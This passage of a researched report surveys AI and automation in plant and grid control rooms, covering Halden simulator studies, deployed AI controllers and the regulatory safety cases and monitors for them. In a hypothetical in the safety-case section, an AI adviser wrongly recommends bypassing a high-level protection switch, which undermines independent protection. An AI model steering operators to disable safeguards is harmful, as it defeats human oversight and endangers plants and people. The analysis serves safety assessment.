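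Two of the studies, both from 2002, varied how much of a written procedure the computer carried out. In the first, at the French power company EDF, routine work was more efficient with automated procedures (p < 0.014). The amount of automation had no significant effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. However, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the computerised procedures. If each participant worked at all three levels of automation, the published statistics imply that there were only six participants.

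The second study tested licensed operators at Halden under four levels of automation. Routine performance and workload did not change significantly. Situation awareness was higher with more automation, contrary to the prediction, but this result was borderline (p = 0.05).

In a third study, in 2009, automation started up a whole plant from cold and brought it to 50% power, while operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched performance scores, video, interviews and a process expert's live judgements for moments when a crew had lost track of the plant's state. They counted 17 probable cases and 127 in which the crew had kept track. After experts examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

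The fourth study raised doubts about the scale. In 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the controllers, interlocks and other automatic devices had done. They could justify almost any ranking, depending on the formula. In a real plant, the amount of automation changes along with the task, so experimenters cannot easily vary one without changing the other.

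Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scope simulator and argued against the model. Defenders of the model replied that the study relied partly on operators' own ratings, used an unsuitable measure of awareness and may have had too few participants to detect the effect. The last objection is hard to answer because small experiments often miss real effects.

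Simulator crews also expect something to go wrong, so they are unlikely to become as inattentive as someone on their 200th quiet night shift. The Halden results are reasonable evidence that trained crews can cope with a lot of automation when they are alert. They are weaker evidence on Bainbridge's concerns, which were lapses of attention and skills that fade over years.

American regulators have also found that automation has mixed effects. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022), participants carried out emergency procedures as part of a three-person crew in a simulated nuclear control room. The automation either acted only after the participant approved or acted unless the participant objected. The second, more automated arrangement made some responses faster, but in some scenarios it increased workload and time pressure, particularly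 on the less complex tasks.

One possible reason is that a person with veto power has to check each action before it happens, at a pace set by the software. Overall, participants' trust in the automation did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. It depended more on their prior attitudes, such as expecting automation to be perfect.

### How many crews an experiment needs

Professional crews are hard to recruit for simulator studies. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project*, one licensed crew took part in studies in Halden's main laboratory in 2022 and seven did in 2023. The researchers also collected data from three crews on training simulators at power plants. Organisations from 12 countries share the project's budget of €14.58 million for 2024 to 2026.

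Suppose crews normally diagnose a fault correctly 90% of the time, and a misleading display cuts this to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual threshold, an experiment needs about

7.85 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 59 crews in each group

where 7.85 is a constant that follows from the chosen threshold and chance of detection. At seven crews a year, 118 crews would take about 17 years. Researchers can reduce the number by giving each crew several scenarios, or by measuring something more graded than right or wrong, such as reaction time. This is why simulator experiments often report on speed and ratings, although plant owners care more about rare serious mistakes.

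### Showing operators what the automation is doing

If operators lose track of automation, an obvious remedy is to show them more of it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) points out that engineers use "transparency" in two opposite senses. In human-factors research, it means that operators can see the automation's goals, activities and limits. In fields such as computer networking, it means that the automation works so smoothly that users don't notice it.

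For the leaking tank, a display that reveals the workings of the level controller would show that the inlet valve is open further than usual. Skraaning and colleagues present emails as evidence that Boeing's engineers deliberately designed MCAS, the system involved in the 737 MAX crashes, to work unnoticed.

Evidence that more transparent automation helps operators is uneven. A 2009 experiment in Halden's full-scope simulator varied transparency, but it also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty, which makes its results harder to interpret. In 2019 Skraaning and Jamieson published a paper on the benefits of transparency for human performance. They have remained cautious about it, and the programme for a Halden meeting (IFE, 2023) lists a keynote by Jamieson called "Should Automation Be Transparent? The Answer Isn't Clear".

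Skraaning and colleagues also reviewed tests of a leading transparency model, which the US military developed for people working with software agents. Performance improved as the model predicts in some experiments but not others. Effects on workload were mostly weak or limited to part of the questionnaire. Several experiments did not report on awareness, and those that did found small effects or none. The results are hard to combine because the displays differed so much between experiments, even when they were supposed to represent the same level of transparency.

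Transparency probably depends on what a display shows and when. During an alarm flood, an operator has little time to read an explanation, and a full account of the automation's reasoning could add to the overload. A one-line message that the controller has run out of valve travel might be more useful.

### Automation that works as designed and still causes trouble

Most of these experiments test operators while automation is helping or after it has stopped, rather than during a systemic failure, when operators must themselves notice a problem that the automation may be hiding.

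In 2024, Skraaning described a smaller laboratory at Halden for studying systemic failures. Operators work one at a time on a simulated small modular reactor, using its original displays and built-in automation. In the scenarios, automatic systems work toward their goals without detecting a fault elsewhere, mask a fault by compensating for it, counteract each other, or operate beyond their limits. The aims are to measure how such failures affect operators and to test ways of helping them.

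IFE's 2023 programme also lists a talk by Skraaning, Daniel Odéen and Jamieson on operators' responses to systemic failures. No results from these experiments appear to be public yet, so it is still uncertain how often trained operators catch such failures. The results could be particularly useful for small reactors, whose designers plan on more automation and fewer operators. *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026), published by the Swedish nuclear regulator SSM, notes that reliable data on these reactors do not exist yet.

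Testing operators individually makes it easier to recruit enough of them and to measure what each one notices. It also removes the colleagues who might catch a mistake, as the shift supervisor did at Davis-Besse when an operator pressed the wrong buttons. The results may therefore understate how well a full crew would do.

### Wrong advice

When an operator and an AI adviser share decisions, the operator has to accept good advice and reject bad advice. An experiment that gives only good advice can't measure the second. In an invented example, operators working alone choose the right remedy 80% of the time. With correct advice they do so 95% of the time, but with wrong advice only 40% of the time. If the adviser is right a fraction *a* of the time, then

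success with the adviser = 0.95 × *a* + 0.40 × (1 − *a*)

This equals 80% when *a* is about 0.73, so an adviser that is right less often than that makes things worse.

The average success rate can improve even when an adviser makes operators worse at handling unfamiliar faults. Suppose the adviser is right about 95% of familiar faults and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and operators alone would handle 80% of both correctly. Suppose also that with the adviser, their success rises to about 92% on familiar faults but falls to about 68% on unfamiliar ones. Since most faults are familiar, their overall success rate would still rise. Plant managers therefore need to know how operators respond to wrong advice as well as how often the adviser is wrong.

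Few published experiments measure this in control rooms, and there appear to be none with licensed crews and a modern AI adviser. In the formaldehyde experiment, the adviser's first recommendation failed in two of the three scenarios, but the software was designed to detect the failure and change its advice, so the volunteers did not have to discover a lasting mistake themselves.

In a cyberattack exercise at Idaho National Laboratory, two licensed operators with 60 years of combined experience handled abnormal conditions on displays that were sometimes correct and sometimes manipulated. Two people are too few to estimate an error rate, and the exercise tested false readings rather than false advice. Operators can compare a reading with other instruments, but advice comes with an interpretation that may discourage further checking.

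*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State News, 2025) reports on a study from another field that linked inaccurate AI to bad decisions by its users. The researchers argue that good AI performance and brief training are not enough to make such systems safe in settings like hospitals and aircraft. They recommend testing people and AI together, with the AI performing well, moderately and badly.

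This is difficult to apply to a control room because participants are likely to check an adviser's advice more carefully once it has misled them. Only the first mistake shows how people treat a system they have learned to trust, so each participant provides one such observation. The experimenter also has to build that trust by giving plenty of correct advice beforehand, which takes up simulator time.

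The formaldehyde simulator could support such a test with few changes. After several correct diagnoses, the adviser could repeatedly report a pressure controller fault when the nitrogen supply has actually failed. The researchers could then count how many participants switch to the backup anyway, and measure how long they take. Halden's programme for 2024 to 2026 includes decision-making under uncertainty with decision aids, so professional crews may eventually face a similar test.

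## AI systems in use in plants and grid control rooms

In a few working plants and grids, AI already moves valves or calls on power stations without an operator approving each step. This work is routine, such as holding a level steady. Elsewhere, companies use AI to suggest plans, check maintenance requests and search documents, but people make the decisions. Most public accounts of these systems come from the companies that sell or run them.

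### A distillation column in Japan

The best-documented closed-loop AI in a chemical plant controls a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials.

Operators used to adjust two of the column's valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the AI's supplier, Yokogawa. They were trying to keep the column's liquid level steady while heating the liquid with as much waste heat as possible, to save steam. Rain or snow could suddenly change the temperature and upset the balance.

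The plant's staff had tried and failed to automate the valves with conventional controllers. Yokogawa (2022) describes general weaknesses that may explain why. A PID controller, which adds a term for the speed of change to the PI rule, performs poorly when several disturbances occur at once. Advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to choose setpoints for such controllers, performs poorly during rapid vaporisation and large changes in the feed.

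Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed a reinforcement learning method for plants in 2018. In the announcement that ENEOS had formally adopted it, Yokogawa (2023) quotes Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute, who called the design of the reward the key to such learning. The reward has to combine goals that conflict. A simplified, invented version might be

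reward = −(level error)² − weight × steam used

Suppose the controller can hold the level exactly with 10 tonnes of steam an hour, or let it drift by 3 percentage points and use 7 tonnes. With a weight of 2 on steam use, the reward is −20 for holding the level and −23 for letting it drift, so the controller holds it. With a weight of 4, the rewards are −40 and −37, so it lets the level drift. Engineers choose the weight to set how much drift to accept for each tonne of steam saved.

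The companies handed over the valves in four steps:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the column, and the controller learned on it by trial and error.
2. They checked its choices against past records, including times when something had gone wrong, and against live readings. If an action was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, they went back to training.
3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
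4. On 17 January 2022, it began to move the valves itself.

The AI ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any substandard product. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalls operators phoning several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They evidently left it running, but the companies have not published what the valves were doing at the time or whether the operators had good reason to worry.

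The controller has now run for more than four years. It keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the staff would like to reach 2%. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limit what it can do, the plant's alarms and interlocks still work, and operators can switch it off.

Sakura also reported no problems caused by the model in those four years. This is a good record for routine control, but it cannot rule out occasional failures. If they occur at random, a record of none in four years is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as

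−ln(0.05) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.75 a year

or one failure every 16 months.

The companies also report that steam use fell by 40% compared with earlier manual control. Because the comparison is with an earlier period, other changes at the plant could also have affected the figure. For example, the plant shut down for maintenance soon after the 35-day run, and maintenance can change how much heat a column needs. The saving is large enough that the AI probably caused much of it.

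It is less clear how well the controller copes with changes to the plant. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa cited as a strength that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. The later customer story describes a new version that started in April 2022, also after a shutdown. These may be different shutdowns, but the two accounts don't establish how much retraining the controller has needed.

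### What the operators no longer do

The ENEOS controller extends automatic regulation to two valves that people previously had to adjust, but it does not diagnose faults. It could hide a fault for the same reason that the level controller hides the leak in the tank. An unusual valve position would be a clue to the fault, but operators may find it harder to spot when the AI often chooses positions that surprise them.

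If operators adjusted the valves day and night, they did so about 96 times a day, or 35,000 times a year. The staff point out that they can stop the AI and return to normal operation, which for these valves meant adjusting them by hand. An operator hired since 2022 may never have adjusted them by hand for a whole shift. Bainbridge's remedy was a short period of manual control every shift, but none of the company accounts mentions such practice.

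Independent evidence is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant*, a report in the trade magazine Automation World, relies on what the two companies said. Japan's economy ministry subsidised the original test, but no evaluation by the ministry appears to be public. Perhaps the best evidence is that ENEOS has kept the controller for four years, since it would have had good reason to switch it off if the plant had been losing product.

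### Balancing the Swiss grid

Closed-loop AI also runs in the control room of Swissgrid, the Swiss grid company. Generation has to match consumption at every moment, so grid companies pay power stations and other suppliers to raise or lower their output at short notice. Swissgrid calls this control energy. According to Swissgrid (2026), its AI tool forecasts how much control energy the grid will soon need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them "fully automatically". Operators regularly check the results.

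The tool works at about level 7 on the scale of Parasuraman and colleagues, since it acts first and people look afterwards. Some AI in grid control rooms therefore does more than give advice. The tool also restores the grid to balance, which is recovery in a narrow sense.

But an imbalance is a normal event with a known remedy. The tool can work without identifying whether a cloud or a broken generator caused the shortage, because more power helps in both cases. If a faulty meter showed a shortage that did not exist, buying power would make the real balance worse, and somebody would have to notice the meter was wrong.

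### Switching advice in the Netherlands

At TenneT, the Dutch grid company, a tool called GridOptions recommends changes to how power lines connect at substations, to prevent overloads. The agents in the L2RPN competitions use the same method in simulation. GridOptions uses forecasts rather than live readings to offer operators several plans for the next 24 hours that balance lower line flows against fewer and simpler switching actions. The operator decides whether to use one of the plans and, if so, arranges the switching.

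Viebahn, Kop and colleagues write in *GridOptions Tool* that cheap switching is a largely unused resource because there are too many possible combinations for people to search. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the tool showed even simple switching plans could cut congestion on lines by 10% to 20%, but that it covered only eight substations and was too slow for real-time use.

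Accounts differ on how established the tool is. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls it one of the first AI tools deployed in a grid control room. For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), Koster watched eight TenneT operators over two half-shifts and described the tool as "in an early stage of development". Operators consulted it to compare its suggestions with their own judgement. Koster's mentor at the company was one of the tool's developers, so the thesis is unlikely to be biased against it.

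One incident that Koster saw shows what the tool does not do for operators. An operator noticed that the load on part of the grid had risen to 110%, although the forecast showed no problem there. Alarms sounded when it reached 120%. The operator thought of two ways to reroute the power and tested both in the control system's analysis software, but neither was enough. Paying a power station to produce less would have taken too long.

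The operator then isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but broke the N-1 rule. Next, the operator arranged for two producers to cut their output by a total of about 50 megawatts. The operator had time to look for the cause only after this. The cause was a plant that was generating 70 megawatts after declaring it would produce nothing.

GridOptions could not have planned for this overload, because the forecasts it depends on, which ran only every one to three hours, did not include it. The operator had to compare several programs to find the mismatch between declared and measured output, although software could have found it by subtracting one from the other for each plant. Koster suggests using AI to check for such mismatches continuously, but a simple alarm might be enough.

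Operators seem to like the tool. All its users took part in the study reported in *User experience evaluation of an AI-based decision-support tool*, and the tool scored highly on almost every measure. Koster is more critical, finding that operators had little opportunity to question the tools or try out their own ideas on them. Both findings could be right, since a tool can be pleasant to use but help little in an emergency.

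Operators would also refuse some suggestions. Researchers at TenneT and Elia Group, which runs grids in Belgium and Germany, showed operators proposed layouts and asked whether they would use them and, if not, why. *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues, 2026) turns the answers into rules for future software. People still do most of the work of finding good layouts. The two European grid companies in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) relied on their operators' experience to do this.

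### Maintenance requests in California

CAISO, which runs most of California's grid, uses generative AI to check requests to take equipment out of service. As the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, it receives more than 700 new requests a day, which take about 40 hours of staff time to review.

The public account comes from an executive at OATI, the company that built the system with CAISO. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, describes several programs that share information:

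- One checks the next day's requests every night, compares them with past ones and flags anything unusual.
- Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources.
- A third watches critical outages during the day and warns of emerging problems.

Reviewers can also see a new map of each area's spare generating capacity. They make all the final decisions.

Checking planned outages matters for situation awareness because grid analysis software needs accurate data on which equipment is out of service. MISO's state estimator failed in 2003 because its model still treated lines that were out as in service. The checks remove one source of such errors, but not those that arise when a line trips unexpectedly.

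According to Khuhro, the system analyses more than 500 requests in less than eight minutes, or about one a second. How much time reviewers save depends on how many requests they still read, and how carefully. If the 40 hours cover all 700 requests, people spend about three and a half minutes on each. They save little of that time if they still read every request with the same care. If they read only the flagged ones, they save a lot but no longer catch what the software missed.

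An audience member asked how to test for missed events. The panel recommended comparing AI with older methods and keeping people involved as a second line of defence. Khuhro gives no figures for how many problems the system misses or how many of its warnings are false.

### Document search in nuclear plants

Nearly all 94 US nuclear reactors have been offered AI this year and most have accepted, according to IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Most of this AI is for finding documents.

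The first such system installed at a US plant was Neutron, made by Atomic Canyon, at Diablo Canyon in California. It runs on eight powerful processors at the site, according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). The plant's owner wanted to cut the time needed to find a document from hours to seconds, as Communications of the ACM reported.

In August 2026, Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, an assistant for the whole US nuclear industry, after a six-month trial whose participants included the operator of 21 reactors. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), one part of NIVA answers questions using regulations, standards and technical reports, and the other searches records of past events by meaning, so users do not have to guess the right keyword.

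Searching past events could help with diagnosis. Before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer with a tool like NIVA might have found the warnings that never reached the plants, if the memos containing them had been in its database. The tool would have helped less during the accident, because the crew would probably have searched for the wrong problem, too much water.

Other tools analyse measurements. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* describes software that detects wear in reactor components during a shutdown. It goes through inspection data and flags places for experts to examine. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* covers research on AI that recognises anomalies in plant data. A human oversees those systems, which have no part in safety-related functions.

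Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make operating decisions at nuclear plants in the short or long term. The Chinese summary in 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026) gives regulation and risk as his reasons. He told Axios, in *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), that the aim is to help workers do more, not replace them.

### How close they come to diagnosis and recovery

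| System | What it reads | What it can do | Who approves | Closest control-room task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS controller | Process data from the column | Move two valves | Nobody, within fixed limits | None; it does regulation |
| Swissgrid's tool | Expected need and offers for control energy | Activate control energy | Nobody; operators check results | Foreseeing, and restoring balance |
| GridOptions | Forecast flows on the grid | Propose switching plans | Operator | Foreseeing, and planning a remedy |
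| CAISO's system | Maintenance requests, procedures, past data | Write reports, answer questions, send warnings | Reviewers | Awareness and some detection |
| NIVA and Neutron | Industry documents; plant records | Find documents and answer questions | Plant staff | Background for diagnosis |

The two systems that act without approval handle everyday variation, while people still diagnose faults. The same is true at ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electricity load in Texas. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses of machine learning: forecasting for batteries and large flexible customers, and detecting odd market prices.

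The best candidate for a counterexample on diagnosis is a claim about Gamma2, a language model for nuclear plants from the company Nuclearn. Oxford (2025), in *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations*, reports that Gamma2 solved a long-standing problem with an auxiliary feedwater pump at a plant in Texas, though the claim appears to come from the company. Such help could be valuable, since pumps of this kind failed at Davis-Besse. But engineers working on a long-standing problem have time to test an answer, whereas the crew at Davis-Besse had minutes.

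More systems may soon come into use. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant and planned to begin a trial in late 2026. Khuhro describes a design from PNNL, a US national laboratory, in which AI agents look for overloads, choose a remedy and rerun contingency analysis to check it. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically for the first time in the United States. The experiment tested power regulation rather than recovery from a fault.

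No public account from 2026 appears to describe AI that both diagnoses a live fault and carries out the recovery in a commercial plant or a transmission control room. Companies may have such systems without disclosing them, but a company whose system worked would have a strong commercial reason to announce it.

### What deployment reports leave out

Accident investigations cover failures and miss the faults that crews corrected, while deployment reports tend to overrepresent successes. Suppose twenty plants try an AI controller, and four keep it while sixteen switch it off. If only the four publish, every report describes a success. The true proportion of successes is unknown, but even in a sponsored article in *AI in nuclear operations*, Martin and Tylecote (2026) concede that results across the nuclear industry "have been mixed".

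Few reports include a comparison group. ENEOS could have measured the steam saving more reliably by randomly assigning each week to AI or manual control, so that weather and maintenance affected both about equally. It had little commercial reason to do so, because every manual week would have used more steam and staff time. Including weeks under a newly tuned conventional controller would have shown how much of the gain needed AI. CAISO could have reviewers handle a random sample of requests without the software and compare the number of problems found with and without it.

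The reports also omit many of the most informative events. An operator who overrides a bad recommendation or switches off a controller has prevented a failure, but the episode may never be reported outside the plant. None of the company accounts gives the number of times ENEOS operators have stopped the AI since 2022. If they have never stopped it, reporting that would strengthen the case for the AI.

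An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) said that few utilities could work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. Investigators could work out the sequence of events at Davis-Besse because a computer had recorded the plant's readings every second. To do the same for an incident involving an AI adviser, they would also need records of the exact inputs it received, the model version, the advice shown to the operator and what the operator did next.

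## What regulators and safety assessors require

Before AI can advise a nuclear plant's operators or act for them, the company running the plant has to convince a regulator that the AI is safe. A good record in use helps, but assessors also want an argument about what happens when the AI is wrong. Nuclear regulators have worked on this in the most detail. Power grid rules are less specific about AI and leave more to the companies.

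### How a safety case works

In Britain, the argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose takes the form of a safety case, a structured justification backed by evidence. A presentation by the consultancy NCC Group (2026) traces the idea to the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform.

A safety case divides one broad claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a trial in which Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and four nuclear companies drafted mock cases for AI that inspects welds and characterises waste. They used three claims:

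1. Engineers have defined well enough what the system must do.
2. The system does it at the start.
3. The system will go on doing it.

All three are hard to support for AI that diagnoses faults. The first requires engineers to state the right answer for every situation, and if they could do that, they could write a conventional program instead. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the same regulator, describes this as a basic obstacle.

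Bye (2026) points out in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that an AI engineer may be content with 94% correct answers, while nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. Showing such a rate by testing, with 95% confidence, takes about three million correct diagnoses in a row, compared with 300 for a failure rate of one in a hundred.

The third claim is difficult to support because retraining an AI system can change its answers in cases unrelated to the reason for retraining. Engineers can usually show that a correction to ordinary software does not affect the rest of the program, but after retraining an AI they have to repeat much of the testing. Even an unmodified AI may perform worse as the plant changes, for example when sensors age.

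NCC Group concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software. But British regulators expect companies to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, so a company can still justify an imperfect AI system if it removes more risk than it adds and the remaining risk is tolerable. To show this, the company would need to know how often operators make mistakes without the AI, which few companies have measured.

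### Trust the AI, or trust something else

A company can claim that the AI itself is reliable, but then it faces all the difficulties above. Or it can assume the AI will sometimes fail and base the safety claim on other equipment. Bye, of the Halden laboratory, describes the second approach as putting the claim on traditional systems that run alongside the AI. ENEOS took this approach with its distillation column, where fixed limits, alarms and interlocks work without the AI.

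The simplest approach is to restrict the AI so tightly that nothing it can do is dangerous. If an AI controller may only move a valve between 70% and 90% open, and the tank is safe at every position in that range, its mistakes can cost money but can't cause an accident. If it controls several valves, engineers have to show that every combination of permitted positions is safe, even when held for hours. NCC Group notes that a random number generator under the same limits would also be safe, so the company that wants to use the AI must also show that it does the job better than a conventional controller.

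If some of the AI's outputs could be dangerous, something has to catch them. NCC Group discusses three kinds of monitor:

- One checks that the inputs resemble the conditions the AI was designed for. Recognising unfamiliar data is still a research problem, and NCC Group advises against relying on it heavily.
- Another watches the AI's internal state, such as its stated confidence. This number usually comes from the AI itself and is not a true probability.
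- The last checks the outputs against fixed limits. It is the easiest to justify, but tight limits also take away much of the benefit of using AI.

A check on an AI's output may catch only some of its mistakes. In one of ONR's cases, AI picks out certain items of nuclear waste by sight, currently with about 80% accuracy, and a conventional radiation detector then checks the items it has picked. The detector protects against wrongly picked items, but if it measures only the picked items, it cannot find the ones the AI missed. By comparison, people sorting by hand currently send nothing to the wrong place.

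### When advice defeats the protection

A protection system is not independent of the AI if the AI can lead an operator to switch it off. Suppose an AI controller fills a tank, and a separate high-level switch closes the inlet before the tank overflows. About once a year, the controller makes a mistake that would cause an overflow. If the switch is left on and fails one time in a thousand, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years, and the company doesn't have to claim that the AI is very reliable.

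Now suppose the same AI also advises the operator. A level meter has drifted and reads low. The AI lets in too much liquid and the switch closes the inlet. Because the meter still shows a normal level, the AI reports that the switch has given a false signal and recommends bypassing it. If it does this in 5% of such events and operators follow the advice 40% of the time, the chance of an overflow in each event is

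0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.021

The tank now overflows about once in 48 years, although the switch is as reliable as before. The 5% figure may also be too low, because the bad reading that caused the overfilling also makes the advice look right.

The AI's advice would add more risk than the switch's own failures if it recommended a wrong bypass in more than one event in 400. Showing that the AI stays within that limit would take about 1,200 such events without a wrong recommendation. The company would therefore have to claim reliability for the AI, which it had set out to avoid.

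A better remedy is to make the bypass harder. The designers could require a second person to approve it after checking the level on a different instrument, without seeing the AI's advice. If that person stopped nine out of ten wrong bypasses, the tank would overflow about once in 330 years. The designers could also forbid the AI to recommend bypasses, though its diagnosis of a faulty switch might still persuade the operator to attempt one.

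Even without AI, operators have overridden protection systems, as the crew at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the emergency injection of cooling water. NCC Group warns that even software for logs and diagnostics can affect safety by influencing the person who reads its output. It also considers advice riskier than plain information, because the reasons behind advice are harder to check.

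The same reasoning applies to document search. Bye sees little regulatory concern when engineers use language models to search records of past events, but thinks a tool that gives operators its findings during an event should meet the requirements for an adviser.

### The RegLab exercise

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency tried out these arguments on plant monitoring in RegLab, a regulatory sandbox where regulators, plant companies and developers work through a proposed technology before anyone applies to use it. About 30 people from seven countries met in Toronto in October 2025, and the agency published the results in 2026.

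The hypothetical AI system would monitor real-time data from many sensors for behaviour that operators don't expect. The agency's account of the workshop lists four aims: detecting faults early, managing changing risks, planning maintenance, and justifying operation closer to the plant's limits. Safety depends far more on the AI in the last case than in the others. If a monitor only adds early warnings, the plant is about as safe as before when it misses a fault, provided that people keep looking for faults themselves. But if the company has reduced its safety margin because of the monitor, there is less time to respond to a fault it misses.

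Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the participants wrote a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards against the diversion of nuclear material, and environmental protection, then examined it over two workshops. According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, they concluded that an AI's explanation is not enough where safety depends heavily on the AI, and that layers of independent protection remain the foundation. They also wanted proof that the data were representative and well managed, since a large quantity of data guarantees neither.

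The participants found that the industry still lacks:

- standards for testing AI
- practical boundaries for where companies may use it
- an agreed way to handle the remaining risk through layers of protection
- training for developers and plant staff
- common labels for plant data

With no agreed tests or boundaries, each company has to work out its own case with its regulator.

Experts disagree about how much explanation AI can give. The RegLab participants want it to show its working in a form that people can measure and audit. NCC Group doubts that current methods produce explanations that are both correct and understandable. Bye thinks the inner workings will probably stay opaque, but that a system might still give the reasons for its conclusion. How much a system can explain probably depends on its design. A program like PRO-AID can list the physical balances that failed, and an operator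 can check each one. A neural network trained on past faults provides no such list unless engineers add a way to produce one.

RegLab's case was hypothetical, so it is not evidence that any regulator would approve such a monitor. The OECD NEA (2025) planned further rounds on operational support, cybersecurity, and using AI to write safety cases.

### Licensed operators and new reactors

American rules for existing nuclear reactors largely prevent an AI system from taking over the controls. Only a person licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may operate the controls that directly change a reactor's power. A licensed operator at the controls must know about and consent to any use of other equipment that could affect the power. Licence candidates take a written exam and an operating test, and licensed operators must requalify regularly.

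To keep a licence active, an operator must normally work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. This ensures that the operator has recently worked in the control room, but an operator can spend those shifts watching automation. Bainbridge was concerned with practice at controlling the process, which depends more on simulator training.

Since 29 April 2026, developers of new American reactors can also seek licences under Part 53, a voluntary set of rules that covers any reactor technology. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that most American reactors were licensed under older rules written largely for big water-cooled plants. The NRC says Part 53 gives developers more flexibility in design and operation, based on risk analysis.

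Under the version of Part 53 that the NRC proposed in 2024, if a reactor could stay safe in an accident without human action, its operators could work under a general licence instead of individual licences from the NRC. The company would run their training and exams. Such a reactor would depend on physical features, like cooling that works without pumps. An AI system that had to act correctly in an accident would be a much weaker reason to relax the licensing requirements.

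K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the US NRC issued Part 53 during a "wholesale revision" of its regulations under a presidential order.

Regulators have much the same concerns about staff at old and new plants. In a 2024 joint paper quoted by NCC Group, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators warned that staff may second-guess an AI system or trust it completely, in which case they are no longer an effective backup. ONR adds that safety cases should consider how relying on AI will affect staff skills over many years.

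Bye expects that people will always have a role in safety-related operation, because some design assumptions will turn out to be false. He asks whether a generation of operators that has only ever monitored will be able to step in. One of his suggestions, which he calls a "wild idea", is to give operators a random mix of good and bad advice to keep them alert. This could be useful in a training simulator, but in a working plant it would put deliberate errors into the system that operators need to trust in an emergency.

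### Rules for grids

North American grid companies must staff their control rooms with operators certified by NERC, whose reliability standards are mandatory. Some of these standards apply to software whether or not it uses AI. One requires a monitor that warns operators if the alarm software fails, a warning that FirstEnergy's operators lacked in 2003. NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations is only guidance.

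Regulators may not know what AI utilities already use. In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to provide a complete inventory of their AI systems, along with their policies for using them. The commission has only opened its inquiry, though Utility Dive (2026) called it an audit. It plans to compare the utilities' procedures with common frameworks for managing AI. Known uses include predicting power cuts and analysing drone images of vegetation, but the commission said the full extent was unclear.

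The commission's definition of AI covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. Both an ordinary load forecast and a program that operates breakers could qualify. The inventory will be much more useful if the companies also report what each system can change and who checks it.

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, has had guidance on AI since May 2025. In its summary of a February 2026 workshop, it stresses that the participating companies must themselves ensure that their uses of AI comply with the law (Ofgem, 2026).

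### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk uses of AI include safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure can function without.

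Whether a system counts therefore depends on its purpose. AI that detects a dangerous overload and disconnects equipment probably would, but a tool that looks for cheaper ways to route power might not, even if operators come to depend on it. The list does not include chemical plants, though another part of the Act can cover AI that serves as a safety component of certain products, such as pressure equipment.

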